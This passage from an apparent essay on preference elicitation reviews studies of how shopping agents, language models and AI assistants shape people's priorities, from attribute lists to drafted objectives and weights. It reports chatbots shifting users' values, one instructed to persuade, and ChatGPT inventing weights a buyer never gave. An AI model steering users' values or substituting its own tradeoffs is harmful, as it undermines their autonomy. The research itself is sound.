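Murray and Häubl consider three explanations. One is priming, in which the question brings the attribute to mind and makes it more likely to influence the person's next decision. They cite an experiment by Naomi Mandel and Eric Johnson, similar to the one with backpacks, in which people who saw pennies in the background of a web page preferred cheaper, less comfortable sofas than people who saw clouds did.

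Ease of comparison also matters. Sorting a list by an attribute makes that attribute easier to use, and people tend to use information in the form they get it. Edward Russo found in 1977 that shoppers gave more weight to unit prices when they saw them in a sorted list.

Murray and Häubl favour inference as the explanation. Shoppers may assume that a competent designer asks about what matters to most buyers, and adjust their own preferences to match. People who know little about tents have good reason to do this, provided the designer is trying to help them.

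The effect lasted when people chose between pairs without a sorted list, which suggests that ease of comparison isn't the whole explanation. This is also some evidence against priming, which normally wears off, although a shopper who has been thinking about price may still believe that price is important after the pennies are gone.

Murray and Häubl rely more on the store where shoppers did not need to make tradeoffs, arguing that only inference explains why the effect disappeared there. In such a store, choosing by any attribute leads to a good tent, so a change in weights matters little, whereas in a store full of tradeoffs even a small change can alter the choice. But this is true whatever caused the change. If lighter tents are also more durable, someone who doubles the weight she puts on lightness will usually still buy the same tent. The missing effect therefore can't show whether shoppers'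 weights changed, or why.

The researchers also told participants different things about why the agent asked about its two attributes, which tests inference more directly.

| Reason given to shoppers | Average time searching | Average number of tents looked at |
|---|---|---|
| Other buyers consider these attributes important | 63 seconds | 7.8 |
| The attributes were picked at random | 82 seconds | 9.0 |
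| Other buyers consider them unimportant, but they deserve some attention | 84 seconds | 9.6 |

Shoppers relied on the list more when they had reason to think its attributes were important. This finding fits the inference explanation, but it is about how long people searched, not how they weighted the attributes. A cleaner test is whether people stop favouring the included attributes when they know the designer picked them at random.

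The explanations may not be fully separable. Weingarten (2016) argues that how easily an attribute comes to mind and how relevant it seems affect each other. In an experiment with several kinds of product, making an attribute more noticeable could change how people judged it. If Weingarten is right, a question about durability can make durability seem important by drawing attention to it, even if the shopper never thinks about why the designer asked.

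Product reviews, like recommendation agents, can affect how much weight people give an attribute. Liu and Karahanna (2017), in *Effects of Online Product Reviews on Attribute Preference Construction*, ran two randomized experiments and a simulated shopping study. The weight people gave an attribute depended more on features of the reviews, such as how much reviewers disagreed about it, than on its relevance to what the person needed.

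### Assistants that hold a conversation

The tent agent asked everyone in a group the same two questions, but many later tools ask none. *The Impact of Trust and Recommendation Quality* (Ebrahimi, Ghasemaghaei and Benbasat, 2022) notes that attention has shifted to agents that infer preferences from data about people, which makes it even harder for a shopper to see what an agent ignores. Conversational shopping assistants ask questions again, and they can choose different ones for each person.

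Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) argue in *Beyond expert users* that asking is often not enough, because shoppers can't answer questions about features they don't understand. Someone who has never heard of lug depth, the depth of the tread on a hiking boot, has no preference about it until the assistant explains that it affects which terrain she can walk on safely. The paper uses a distinction from economics between search, experience and credence features. A shopper can state a preference about a search feature, such as price, as soon as someone asks. She needs to see examples before she can judge an experience feature, and she needs an explanation before she can judge a credence feature, such as fabric when she doesn't know either option.

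In one study, 25 people imagined shopping for a sweater and answered questions about ten features. Everyone asked for examples or an explanation at least once, and 44% asked for both. People went on to state a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples and in 75% after an explanation. Any written preference counted, so the figures don't show how people arrived at theirs. As with the master lists of objectives, some may have discovered what they wanted, and others may have picked up a preference from the explanation.

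Saracay and colleagues then built a benchmark of simulated shoppers from data on clothes, films and books. A simulated clothes shopper starts with opinions on about 4 features, although about 37 apply to the item she wants. The assistant has five turns of conversation, then recommends five items, and she picks one using only the preferences she has formed. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was given all of a shopper's preferences at the start, it found the right item 94.3% of the time. After a conversation, the shopper picked the right item 27.6% of the time. None of the five models tested exceeded 56% after a conversation in any of the three product categories. Newer models may do better, but the gap suggests that the assistants were much better at searching than at helping shoppers work out what they wanted.

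Assistants score higher on the benchmark for raising features, but it can't reveal the problem seen in the tent experiment. Each simulated shopper has one right item, and her preference on every feature is whatever that item offers. Learning about a feature can therefore only bring her closer to the right answer. A real hiker who has just heard about lug depth may give it too much weight and buy boots that grip well but hurt her feet. Saracay and colleagues acknowledge that real people's preferences may also be less stable than those of their simulated shoppers.

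The timing of the questions matters too. In a small study, *When and How to Ask* (2026), participants chose which of an assistant's replies they preferred in scripted conversations. When the shopper's needs were vague, participants mostly preferred questions about attributes. As the needs became clearer, they increasingly preferred to see example products. The study didn't measure how the replies affected what people wanted, but it implies that people welcome questions about attributes when their preferences are least settled and probably easiest to influence.

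### Rules for whoever picks the questions

A shopping assistant that asks only about features people already have in mind leaves them unaware of others, but raising a few new ones may make those seem more important than they are. Designers can limit this problem but can't eliminate it.

The simplest step is to list the omitted attributes next to the results, for example "durability and fabric were not considered". The tent experiment suggests that such statements have some effect, since shoppers who knew the attributes were picked at random searched about 30% longer than those who thought them important. Showing people their own answers also helps. Kramer (2007), in *The Effect of Measurement Task Transparency on Preference Construction*, argues that how people respond to a personalised offer may depend on how easily they can recognise the preferences they stated earlier.

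Explaining a recommendation can also mislead. Weidig and Kuehnl propose that firms use explanatory messages partly to make customers see themselves as the cause of a recommendation. The message "Based on your answers" is true of the job site's ranking, but it leaves out that the designer chose the questions.

Designers also can't count on shoppers to correct for a skewed list. Murray and Häubl expect people to be overconfident about resisting an agent's influence. In Schleef's *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms* (2026), people chose from ranked lists of lotteries. One algorithm ranked the lotteries by their expected value to the person, and the other also considered the platform's interests. After ten rounds with each, people could pay to change their chances of getting either one for ten more choices. They offered only about 15 cents more for every extra dollar they stood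 to gain from the better algorithm.

Letting shoppers add attributes is more useful, particularly if they do it before seeing the designer's list. Someone who types "must survive strong wind" at the start has added durability to the ranking herself. But an added attribute helps only if the store has data on it, and the tool should tell her when the store has none.

Designers can also vary which attributes appear and in what order. *Persuasive Recommendation* points out that people tend to remember the first and last items in a list best, and that a recommendation tool contains several lists, including its questions, comparison table and results. A store with many users can ask randomly chosen groups about different attributes and then offer everyone the same pair of products, as Häubl and Murray did. If the groups choose differently, the questions are shaping what people want.

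The tool can run a smaller version of this check with a single shopper. After ranking the tents for her, it can show her two, one better on an attribute it asked about and the other better on one it left out, and ask which she prefers. If her choice contradicts the ranking, the tool should ask her about the missing attribute and rank the tents again.

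## Having a language model draft objectives and decision models

The designer of a shopping tool chooses one list of attributes for all shoppers, but a language model like the one behind ChatGPT can write a new list for each decision in about a minute. It can also draft the rest of an analyst's work, including the hierarchy, scales, scores, weights and diagram of uncertainties. Researchers have tested most of these steps, but often on models that are now outdated. Their results are therefore a better guide to which mistakes to look for than to how often a current model makes them.

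### Objectives

*ChatGPT vs. Experts* (Simon and Siebert, 2025) compares objectives drafted by a language model with those in six published analyses by experienced decision analysts. The analyses covered evacuating large buildings, appraising junior soldiers, supplying energy to the US Department of Defense, planning cybersecurity, developing automated driving systems and choosing early-stage drugs. The researchers used organisations' decisions because what makes a good list of objectives for a personal decision depends on the person.

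For each decision, the two researchers gave two prompts to GPT-4o Mini, a small OpenAI model. The simple prompt asked for objectives in one sentence and required each to begin with "maximize" or "minimize". The detailed prompt also explained Keeney's nine properties of a good set of objectives and asked for fundamental objectives instead of means objectives. Both researchers then rated all 12 lists from 1 to 7 on each property, and their ratings agreed closely. At least one author of each original analysis reviewed the ratings and suggested a few changes.

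The researchers tried two more techniques on two of the decisions. One added Keeney's prompts for thinking of objectives, such as making a wish list, so that the model worked in steps. The other gave the model an expert's critique of its list and asked for a revision. The last two columns show the ratings before and after using both.

| Property | Median of the 12 lists | Cybersecurity, detailed prompt, then both techniques | Drugs, detailed prompt, then both techniques |
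|---|---|---|---|
| Understandable | 6.25 | 5, then 6.5 | 6.5, then 6 |
| Controllable | 5 | 4.5, then 5.5 | 5.5, then 6 |
| Measurable | 5 | 4, then 5 | 6, then 6 |
| Operational | 5 | 4, then 5 | 6, then 6 |
| Essential | 3 | 2.5, then 5.5 | 4, then 5.5 |
| Nonredundant | 3 | 2, then 5 | 2.5, then 5 |
| Complete | 2.75 | 3, then 4 | 5, then 4.5 |
| Decomposable | 2.75 | 1.5, then 4.5 | 3, then 4.5 |
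| Concise | 2 | 2, then 4.5 | 2, then 5 |

Most of the objectives were sensible individually, but the lists as a whole were poor. Eleven of the 12 lists had exactly 20 objectives, many of which were means rather than ends. The lists for automated driving included minimizing response time, which matters because it prevents crashes, but left out speed and comfort. The lists for evacuating buildings left out the risk to rescuers.

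The detailed prompt hardly helped. It raised 15 of the 54 ratings, ten of them by half a point, and lowered six. The model largely failed to follow the instruction to leave out means objectives.

Using both further techniques cut each list to six objectives. The researchers measured the improvement over the detailed prompt with Cliff's delta, the chance that a random rating from one group is higher than a random rating from the other, minus the chance that it is lower. The delta was 0.167 for working in steps, 0.231 for the critique and 0.386 for both. Part of this gain came from the expert who wrote the critique, and a person without that training could not easily reproduce it.

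The researchers knew that a model had written the lists. They judged completeness against the published analyses, so the model could get little credit for a good objective that the original analysts had overlooked. Simon had co-written one of the six analyses and Siebert another. The model's lists for those two decisions got the four highest ratings for completeness, so the researchers don't seem to have been harsher when their own work was the standard.

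All the rated lists came from GPT-4o Mini. The researchers tried some of the prompts on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-2, and found broadly the same faults, except that Gemini wrote shorter lists. Gemini's six objectives for defence energy still overlapped. Three were about using less energy and two about replacing fossil fuels, and none mentioned cost or safety.

The test dates from 2025, so it doesn't show what current models can do. The journal's publisher, INFORMS, quotes the researchers in its press release, *Generative AI Can Brainstorm Objectives but Needs Human Expertise for Decision Quality* (2025), as writing that AI "cannot yet distinguish what truly matters". Lists from one small model are weak evidence for such a broad conclusion.

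The study also didn't rate any lists by ordinary people. Keeney reviewed the two lists for evacuating buildings and said they were "better than most individuals could create". His experiments with Bond and Carlson give him good reason to think so, though he would not use either list to compare options. A fairer comparison would rate people's and models' lists on the same scale, without telling the raters which lists came from models. *Assessing the Quality of Large Language Models and Human Inputs* (Abbas, Hupman and Monger, 2026) proposes a framework for judging what both models and people contribute to a decision, with two benchmark case studies.

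### Correcting a draft

Simon and Siebert recommend a procedure in four steps:

1. People write their own list of objectives, and then a model writes another.
2. People merge the two. They keep an objective that appears in only one list if it is essential and doesn't repeat another.
3. The model rewords the objectives to make them clearer and easier to measure. People then group similar ones and remove overlaps.
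4. People check the whole list against the decision they face.

People list their own objectives first so that the model's list doesn't limit what they think of, as sample objectives did for students in one experiment by Bond and colleagues.

The researchers illustrated the procedure with the defence energy decision. They merged an invented human list of nine objectives with a model's list of 12, and kept nine. The model then reworded "minimize energy consumption" as minimizing energy use without reducing mission capability, which combines two objectives. The researchers kept only mission capability, because other objectives already covered the effects of using energy. They finished with six objectives, but noted that one, a less vulnerable supply, might still be a means rather than an end for the department as a whole. People still do much of the work in this example, and it doesn't test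 whether the procedure produces better lists than an analyst working alone.

*CritLens* (Wu, Zhou et al., 2026) helps people correct a language model's draft criteria by checking them against customer reviews. GPT-5.2 proposes the criteria, and the system shows which reviews none of the criteria cover. A purchasing executive used it to choose printers for staff working from home. The model's 15 detailed criteria covered 59% of the review passages. Among the rest, the executive found many complaints about clogged print heads and added reliability as a criterion, which moved the second-ranked printer ahead of the first-ranked one.

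In another case, a management professor used the system to choose a Paris hotel for a business trip. He deleted four of the model's criteria, including distance to meetings and workspace in the room, because no reviews mentioned them. This correction is questionable, because the travellers may care about the distance to their meetings even though other guests have no reason to write about it. Reviews can remind people of objectives they had forgotten, but if no review mentions a criterion, that only means the information has to come from somewhere else, such as a map.

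Eight students who tried the system rated it 4.1 out of 5 for helping them find criteria efficiently. The study had no comparison group, so it is unclear whether they would have done as well by reading the reviews.

### Hierarchies, scales and rules

Bohanec, Rajkovič and Rajkovič (2025), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used chatbots for a whole analysis. Their method, DEX, rates options in words such as "low" or "good" and combines these ratings using tables of rules instead of weights. They posed as an ordinary buyer looking for an electric car in Slovenia for up to €35,000, and gave similar prompts to ChatGPT-o3 and DeepSeek-V3.

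Both chatbots produced detailed criteria within about a minute. Bohanec and colleagues consider this the models' most important contribution and think it can save days or weeks of work. ChatGPT then arranged the criteria in a tree, which the researchers compared to the work of the best university students.

Even so, the tree has some of the faults that Simon and Siebert found. It lists electricity cost per 100 km under running costs and electricity use per 100 km under range, although the cost is the use multiplied by the price of electricity. It also lists peak charging power next to charging time, although more power matters mainly because it shortens charging.

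The rule tables need even more careful checking. This is ChatGPT's table for the cost of buying a car:

| Price after subsidy | Registration fee 0.5% | Fee 1% | Fee 1–2% | Fee above 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to €25,000 | Very low | Low | Low | Medium |
| €25,000–30,000 | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| €30,000–33,000 | Medium | Medium | Medium | High |
| €33,000–35,000 | High | High | High | High |

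Bohanec and colleagues call the table valid because it covers every combination and a higher price or fee never improves the rating. But it rates the cost of a €24,000 car with a 2.5% fee as "medium" and that of a €29,000 car with a 0.5% fee as "low", even though the totals with fees are €24,600 and €29,145. The model treated the fee as nearly as important as the price, although the fee amounts to a few hundred euros and the prices differ by thousands. People make the same mistake when they set weights without looking at the range of each attribute.

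The later steps went worse. ChatGPT's tree needed 20 rule tables, but when the researchers asked how it had ranked the cars, it mentioned only three of them and then gave weights of 0.4 for cost, 0.4 for capability and 0.2 for responsibility. The buyer had never given any weights. In another session, it gave 3.15 as the total of a formula whose correct total was 3.2. Bohanec and colleagues recommend using a model to draft criteria and find data about the options, and specialised software to apply the rules. They judged the results themselves and did not measure how often each fault occurred, but readers can easily check the faults in the printed examples.

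### Scores and uncertainties

A model can also fill in the table of scores. Bina, Luong and colleagues (2025), in *On Large Language Models as Data Sources for Policy Deliberation*, asked GPT-4 to score local climate policies on nine aspects of quality of life, such as health and the local economy, and on how well they would limit climate change or help people adapt to it. They used these scores to rank the policies, then made a second ranking using scores from members of their university lab, who had studied background material. The two rankings roughly agreed.

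The researchers conclude that GPT-4 can supply a first draft for public discussion. This seems reasonable, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because two sets of scores can differ on many criteria and still produce similar rankings when combined. The people in the lab were also mostly students, neither experts nor residents of the places concerned. Bina and colleagues suggest that officials should perhaps consult the public before judging how a policy affects people's well-being.

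The source of the scores also matters. In the system by Wu and colleagues, a hotel's score on a criterion is the average star rating of the reviews that mention it. If a guest complains about noise but gives the hotel five stars, the hotel's quietness score goes up. The researchers acknowledge using overall ratings and suggest having a model rate each criterion separately.

When outcomes are uncertain, analysts often draw an influence diagram, which shows the decisions, uncertain events and objectives, with arrows for what affects what. Computers could draft these diagrams before language models existed. The program in *Graph-Grammar Assistance for Automated Generation of Influence Diagrams* turned a list of a patient's concerns into a diagram, based on the typical role of each kind of medical term. Analysts then had to assess the probabilities and how much the patient valued each outcome.

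*LAMDA*, an article in *Decision Analysis*, describes a system that uses a language model to turn ordinary text into a diagram. The system prompts the model for each part, checks the results and has the model redo any that fail. On the researchers' own set of typical decision problems, it made better decisions than a model working alone or one prompted to reason step by step. The researchers also applied it to discussions among groups of disease control experts about a hypothetical pandemic, where it combined the opinions of several sources in one analysis. They describe the diagrams as subject to human review. A draft diagram is useful for this because missing arrows and events are easier to spot in a diagram than in a page of text.

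### Comparing objectives in pairs

Several research teams have had models make the pairwise comparisons for the analytic hierarchy process. Wu and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 on 20 decisions in fields such as travel, health and finance, which produced 117 tables of comparisons. They calculated each table's consistency ratio, which compares its contradictions with those expected from random answers. Of the 117 tables, 67 (57%) met the usual limit of 0.1. A program then brought all 117 under the limit by changing some comparisons while keeping as close as possible to the original weights.

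People contradict themselves too. Han, Benamara and Zaraté (2026), in *Integrating the Analytic Hierarchy Process with Large Language Models*, had pairs of law students use the method on legal questions, and discarded 12 of the 20 sets of answers because the criteria were invalid or inconsistent. The tasks differ too much to say whether people or models are more consistent.

Han and colleagues then tested four small or older models on 60 of these questions. One version of the method put all the steps in a single prompt, another went through them in turn, and two others divided them among several copies of a model, called agents. The table shows the share of correct answers.

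| | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question, with examples | 68% | 68% | 72% | 73% |
| All steps in one prompt | 67% | 53% | 63% | 78% |
| One step at a time | 43% | 43% | 67% | 70% |
| Agents with roles set by the researchers | 37% | 67% | 68% | 62% |
| Agents with roles set automatically | | | 65% | 82% |

The method helped only GPT-4o mini, and only in two of the four versions. The larger gain, from 73% to 82%, is five more correct answers out of 60, which could easily be chance. Han and colleagues still conclude that the method improves agreement with experts, particularly for stronger models. Newer models may well follow the steps more reliably.

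The criteria a model lists may also have little to do with its answer. With GPT-4o mini, another model most often judged the step-by-step version's criteria to be the closest to the students' own. But that version's answers matched the students' only 61% of the time, compared with 80% for the single prompt. A reader who finds the criteria sensible could easily trust a wrong answer.

These questions, such as which legal category a trademark belongs to, also had correct answers. They test whether a model can judge a case, not whether it can tell how much one person values free evenings compared with pay.

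### When the model supplies the weights

A person can correct a model's draft list of objectives before it affects her choice. If the model also supplies the weights, it makes the tradeoffs for her. Some systems are designed to do this. *DecisionFlow* (Chen, 2025) describes one that infers a utility function and uses it to choose an option. The system was up to 30% more accurate than strong prompts on two benchmarks of high-stakes decisions. *DeLLMa* (2024) describes a system for farming and investment decisions that forecasts the unknowns, works out a utility function intended to match the user's goals and picks the option with the highest expected utility.

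This makes some sense for investments, because most investors want higher returns, though they differ in how much risk they will accept. But a benchmark can only measure accuracy if its questions have correct answers, and the right choice among the three jobs depends entirely on what the woman wants.

Suppose a model gave her the weights ChatGPT applied to the cars, with 0.4 for pay, 0.4 for evenings and 0.2 for learning. These look balanced, and she might accept them without questioning them.

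| | Job A | Job B | Job C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her weights (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| The model's weights (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

Job B now wins. The model's weights imply that a weekly evening hour is worth $2,500 a year and a level of learning $3,750, while she had said $2,000 and $1,500. Unless someone shows her these figures, she can't tell that the recommendation rests on tradeoffs she would reject.

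Bohanec and colleagues warn that the preferences in a model's rules are generalized from the many sources it was trained on. Such preferences may be reasonable for people on average and still be wrong for a particular person. The purchasing executive who worked with Wu and colleagues gave the example of buying the same printers for two departments. Designers need accurate colour, and the finance staff need fast two-sided printing. Using weights halfway between the two departments' could lead to a printer that suits neither.

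The woman also loses the chance to work out what she wants. By getting her weights from a model, she skips the kind of tradeoffs that settled people's preferences in the experiment with unpleasant noises, so she may have little idea what to say if employer A offers her $3,000 more to work a later shift.

The usual checks don't help much either. Asking a model the same question in two ways tests only whether its answers are consistent, and correcting its table of comparisons makes the numbers agree with each other without bringing them any closer to the decision maker's.

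Using a language model to set the weights for a public decision also makes it unclear who is responsible for them. Critics of the Department of Energy's site ranking could ask why four of its managers, rather than state officials, had set the weights. If a model had supplied them, the department could have presented them as neutral, even though it would still have chosen the model and written the prompt.

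A model's draft weights are harder for a person to correct than its draft list of objectives. Since people start from the numbers a method suggests, someone given the model's weight of 0.2 for learning may lower it only to 0.15 when her own figure would have been 0.1. Setting her own weights before looking at the model's is safer. If the two sets of weights favor different jobs, she can ask what the model's weights imply in dollars and whether the model's reasons for them apply to her.

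Sometimes the weights matter little. Bohanec and colleagues think a few simple prompts are enough for a common purchase such as a phone, where most people want similar things and a mistake does little harm. A model can also help with the job offers without choosing any weights. It could point out that job B dominates job D and that the choice between A and B depends on how much she values an evening hour, and leave that judgment to her.

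## Having an AI assistant conduct the elicitation

A language model can draft objectives for the woman choosing a job without knowing anything about her, but it has to ask her how much she values an evening hour. Its designer can instruct it to ask questions and never recommend a job, so that she makes the choice herself. One recent experiment tested whether such an instruction stops an assistant from influencing what people value.

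### A thinking partner that recommends nothing

In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) had 200 American adults give advice on three dilemmas from Reddit posts, each of which set personal interests against obligations to other people. In one, someone has to choose between a better-paid job in another city and staying where their partner likes living. In another, a 23-year-old wants to move out of a home where he provides most of the care for a younger sibling.

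After writing advice on each dilemma, participants filled in a third of a standard questionnaire about values. They read 19 short descriptions of people and rated each from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). The main score was

personal focus = average rating of 7 items on independence, pleasure and success − average rating of 10 items on security, tradition and care for others

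Nobody used AI for the first or last dilemma. For the middle one, 150 participants talked with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. All three models had the same prompt, which named no values and instructed the models to help people reason, "never telling them what to recommend and never settling it for them". The other 50 read a fixed text, assembled from the three models' output, that restated the considerations already in the dilemma.

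| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in personal focus beyond the readers' rise, in scale points | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| The same, in standard deviations | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.37 |

Most of the shift came from higher ratings for success and achievement. Ratings of concern for others fell by at most 0.2 points.

By the last dilemma, the gap between talkers and readers had shrunk to between −0.06 and 0.08 points, which could be chance. The talkers' scores had fallen by 0.20 to 0.27, and the readers' had risen by another 0.11. So the effect of the conversation had largely gone, although part of the gap closed because the readers' scores rose.

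In their advice, participants also reused more words from their own conversation than from someone else's conversation with the same model about the same dilemma, but they rarely copied phrases. Their advice covered a narrower set of ideas, though this was clear only for ChatGPT, and different people's advice did not become more alike. The researchers did not score which option people recommended, so it is unclear whether the shift in values changed what anyone recommended.

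The experiment has other limits. Talking took three or four minutes longer than reading, so the extra time to think may explain some of the shift. No group talked to a human, who might have shifted people's answers just as much. The dilemmas belonged to strangers, and people may respond differently when the decision is their own. The questionnaire measures broad values, so a shift of 0.4 points can't be converted into dollars per evening hour.

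Even so, the result weakens the common defence that these assistants leave people's priorities alone because they recommend nothing. An assistant that makes no recommendations may still affect those priorities, since it selects which considerations to mention and how long to discuss them. Participants' opinions of the models didn't predict whose priorities shifted, so user satisfaction isn't evidence of neutrality either.

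Rahman and colleagues suspect that the three models moved people the same way because commercial models lean towards Western, individualist values. That is plausible but untested, and the models' shared prompt and opening question could also explain the similarity. The shift may not be a distortion, since some participants may have noticed a personal interest they had been ignoring. If even reading a fixed text was followed by some drift, no interviewer can promise to have no effect. An interviewer can therefore be called neutral only relative to something else, such as a human analyst or a printed questionnaire.

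For elicitation, the timing matters most. If the woman discusses her offers with an assistant before setting her weights, success may be unusually prominent in her mind when she sets them. The researchers suggest measuring people's values before the conversation, independently of it, or again later.

### When the assistant does have a direction

The shift faded in a conversation with no persuasive aim. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) instructed a chatbot to change people's minds. Their 53 participants rated how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, then discussed four of the acts with this chatbot and had unrelated conversations with a neutral one.

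People whom the chatbot pushed towards leniency lowered their average rating from 7.5 to 7.1 out of 9, and two weeks later it was 7.0. Those it pushed towards strictness raised theirs from 3.2 to 4.4, and two weeks later it was 4.7. Ratings barely changed after the neutral conversations, and participants found the persuasive and neutral chatbots equally likeable and convincing. The persuasive chatbot nearly always pushed towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift there by themselves, but the researchers report that further analysis ruled out this drift as the explanation for the changes.

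A chatbot can also influence people by framing the same facts differently. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), 336 Americans discussed defence spending with one of three chatbots. All three used the same budget facts, but one framed them in favour of cuts, one in favour of increases, and one neutrally. Compared with people who talked to the neutral chatbot, participants who talked to the other two moved towards the position their chatbot favoured. Some moved the other way, including over half of the liberals who got the pro-increase chatbot. Checking an assistant's facts would miss this kind of influence.

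### What researchers check the answers against

The most demanding test of a preference profile produced by an AI assistant is to compare it with what the person later decides. In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026), a language model interviewed 46 people for an hour each. A model given the transcripts then tried to predict their decisions on questions that involved values. It did no better than a model that knew nothing about the person, or than always guessing the majority's answer. The transcripts did help it identify people's personality types.

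The study had only 46 participants, so it could rule out only improvements of more than about three percentage points. Still, it supports the analysts' habit of asking about definite amounts. Someone can describe herself for an hour as ambitious and devoted to her family without revealing whether she would give up $12,000 for six evening hours. By contrast, the survey that helped predict students' college applications a year ahead asked about features of colleges.

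Another check is to compare the result with an established method. *AI and My Values* (2026) describes a model that inferred people's values from casual chats. Its profiles agreed moderately (a rank correlation of 0.58) with those from a questionnaire based on the same theory of values that Rahman and colleagues used. In a blind comparison of the two profiles, 75% of participants preferred the questionnaire's. Their preference is useful evidence, but they may have chosen whichever profile was more flattering.

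Many systems have been tested only on simulated people. *Let's Have a Conversation* (2026) uses a language model to play people such as a school principal who wants the school day to start later. The simulated principal has a hidden table of values and expresses them indirectly, by worrying about after-school programmes. *ParetoChat* (2026) also uses simulated decision makers.

Of these systems, *GUIDE* (Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues, 2026) works most like an analyst. It keeps 200 possible sets of weights, each with a probability. When the person answers a question, the sets that fit the answer become more probable. The system then asks the question with the largest expected reduction in uncertainty about the ranking, and it stops when the ranking settles. For the three job offers, its questions would soon focus on the price of an evening hour. In tests on simulated investors, GUIDE recommended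 better portfolios after a few questions than earlier systems did, but mixing several types of question made its later results less stable.

GUIDE also has weaknesses that analysts would recognise. It sometimes asks which of two objectives matters more, and people will probably neglect the ranges unless the question states them. It also starts from survey data about similar investors, so it needs fewer questions but favours typical preferences until the person's answers outweigh that data.

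Simulated people let researchers score a system exactly, because the right answer is known. But the system's questions can't change a simulated person's values. These tests can show whether a system recovers preferences efficiently, but they can't detect an influence like the one Rahman and colleagues found.

### Feeling understood

Asking questions can also affect how carefully people read the answer. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, gave 180 people everyday tasks such as choosing a smart lock. Each task had firm requirements, such as having the lock installed within a week. For half the participants, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences, such as whether they wanted to install the lock themselves, and then fitted its answer to their replies. Two of the three answers each person saw broke one requirement, perhaps by proposing installation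 in two weeks.

| | No questions | Questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reading the answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Flawed answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People who had answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. Some of their extra acceptance was reasonable, because the answers they received fit their preferences better. More worryingly, people in this group pointed out the mistake 23% of the time when it was in a part of the task the assistant had asked about, compared with 37% when it was elsewhere.

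An assistant that has just asked the woman about her evenings could therefore recommend a job with regular evening shifts, and she might be less likely to notice. An analyst's client may also be less watchful, but the analyst is there to go through the table with her.

### The analysts' practices, one by one

Analysts have developed habits that guard against many of these problems. Most of the non-AI tests listed below used questionnaires, so they are better evidence about the habits themselves than about how analysts work with clients.

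| Practice | Tested without AI | Tested with AI | What an assistant could do cheaply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask before suggesting | Yes. Students who saw sample objectives first missed more of their own | Partly. Zheng and colleagues tested how people treated the answer, not whether they listed more objectives | Hold back its own list until she has finished hers |
| Separate ends from means | Hardly, although analysts rely on it | Only in drafting, where models often listed means as ends | Ask "Why is that important?" about every item |
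| State the ranges | Yes. Weights followed the ranges better when the questions mentioned them | Apparently not | Ask again when a new offer changes a range |
| Ask in two ways | Yes. Choosing and matching gave different answers | Only on simulated people, by Tiwari and colleagues | Ask in dollars, in hours and as a choice |
| Reverse the order | Yes. The order of even swaps changed people's choices | Apparently not | Start half its users with pay and half with evenings |
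| Show the implied weights | Hardly | Systems exist, but the evidence that they improve decisions is thin | Convert each answer into dollars per hour |
| Keep a record | Hardly, although written reports are standard | Partly, in tests of whether models remember preferences | Save every question and answer |
| Return later | Yes. Most ratings that shifted during a choice recovered within a week | Yes, within a session by Rahman and colleagues and after two weeks by Teng and colleagues | Repeat a few questions a week later |

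Showing people the weights is mostly a matter of design. GUIDE stores its weights where people can inspect and edit them, and *From Weights to Words* (2026) describes a way to turn a model's inferences about someone's preferences into sentences she can correct. This could help someone who would never open a table of weights, but a sentence such as "you value free time highly" leaves out how much she would give up for it. A specific tradeoff, such as "you would give up $2,000 a year for one more free evening hour a week," is easier to dispute.

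An AI assistant needs a record of the person's preferences more than an analyst with a notebook does. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (2025) tests whether models still follow a preference after up to 100,000 tokens (pieces of words) of unrelated conversation. One error it counts is attributing a preference to someone who never stated it. *MAESTRO* (2026) stores preferences outside the conversation for this reason. The record should also show where each preference came from. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) includes a prompt requiring the assistant to note what the user said to indicate each preference and to leave out any preference without such evidence.

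### What does not carry over

An assistant can spend as long as an elicitation needs, but the client's time is still limited. A decision conference takes days, while participants in the thinking-partner experiment typically sent five messages. *Analyzing Human Heuristics and Strategies in Everyday Decision-Making Conversations* (2026) describes a tension for designers, who must provide the structure that good reasoning needs while keeping the light, conversational feel that people want. All eight practices might take an hour, which most people would not spend on an everyday choice. They might spend it on choosing a job, especially if the assistant spread the questions over several days.

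A client also pays the analyst, can ask why he framed a question a certain way, and can dismiss him. An analyst who has written a report has to defend it. The company that runs an AI assistant writes the assistant's instructions, may not publish them, and can change them overnight. It may also earn money from what the user decides, as sellers who design shopping tools do.

The woman also talks to her assistant alone, whereas the imaging experts and the Cheakamus committee could challenge an analysis as a group. The assistant learns about her partner's wishes only from her. An assistant could interview both of them separately and combine their objectives, as facilitators do with cognitive maps.

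The largest difference between an AI assistant and a human facilitator is scale. Suppose one way of asking questions leads 2% of people to choose a better-paid job they would otherwise have turned down. A facilitator who asks that way affects a handful of clients, and another facilitator may lean the other way. If one assistant asks a million people that way about a close decision, 20,000 of them take the better-paid job because of it. Nobody would notice this from a single conversation. Switching to another company's assistant might not help, because all three models in the experiment moved people in nearly the same direction.

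### Why an assistant may be easier to check

The same uniformity makes an assistant easier to audit than a human facilitator. Nobody can rerun a decision conference with the facilitator's tone of voice changed. An outside auditor could read an assistant's page of instructions and the transcripts of its conversations, and could put the same questions to it a thousand times.

The company can also vary the questions at random. Suppose half the users hear about pay first and half about evenings first, and everyone then names a price for an evening hour. If those prices have a standard deviation of $1,000, then to have an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of $50 at the usual 5% level, the company needs

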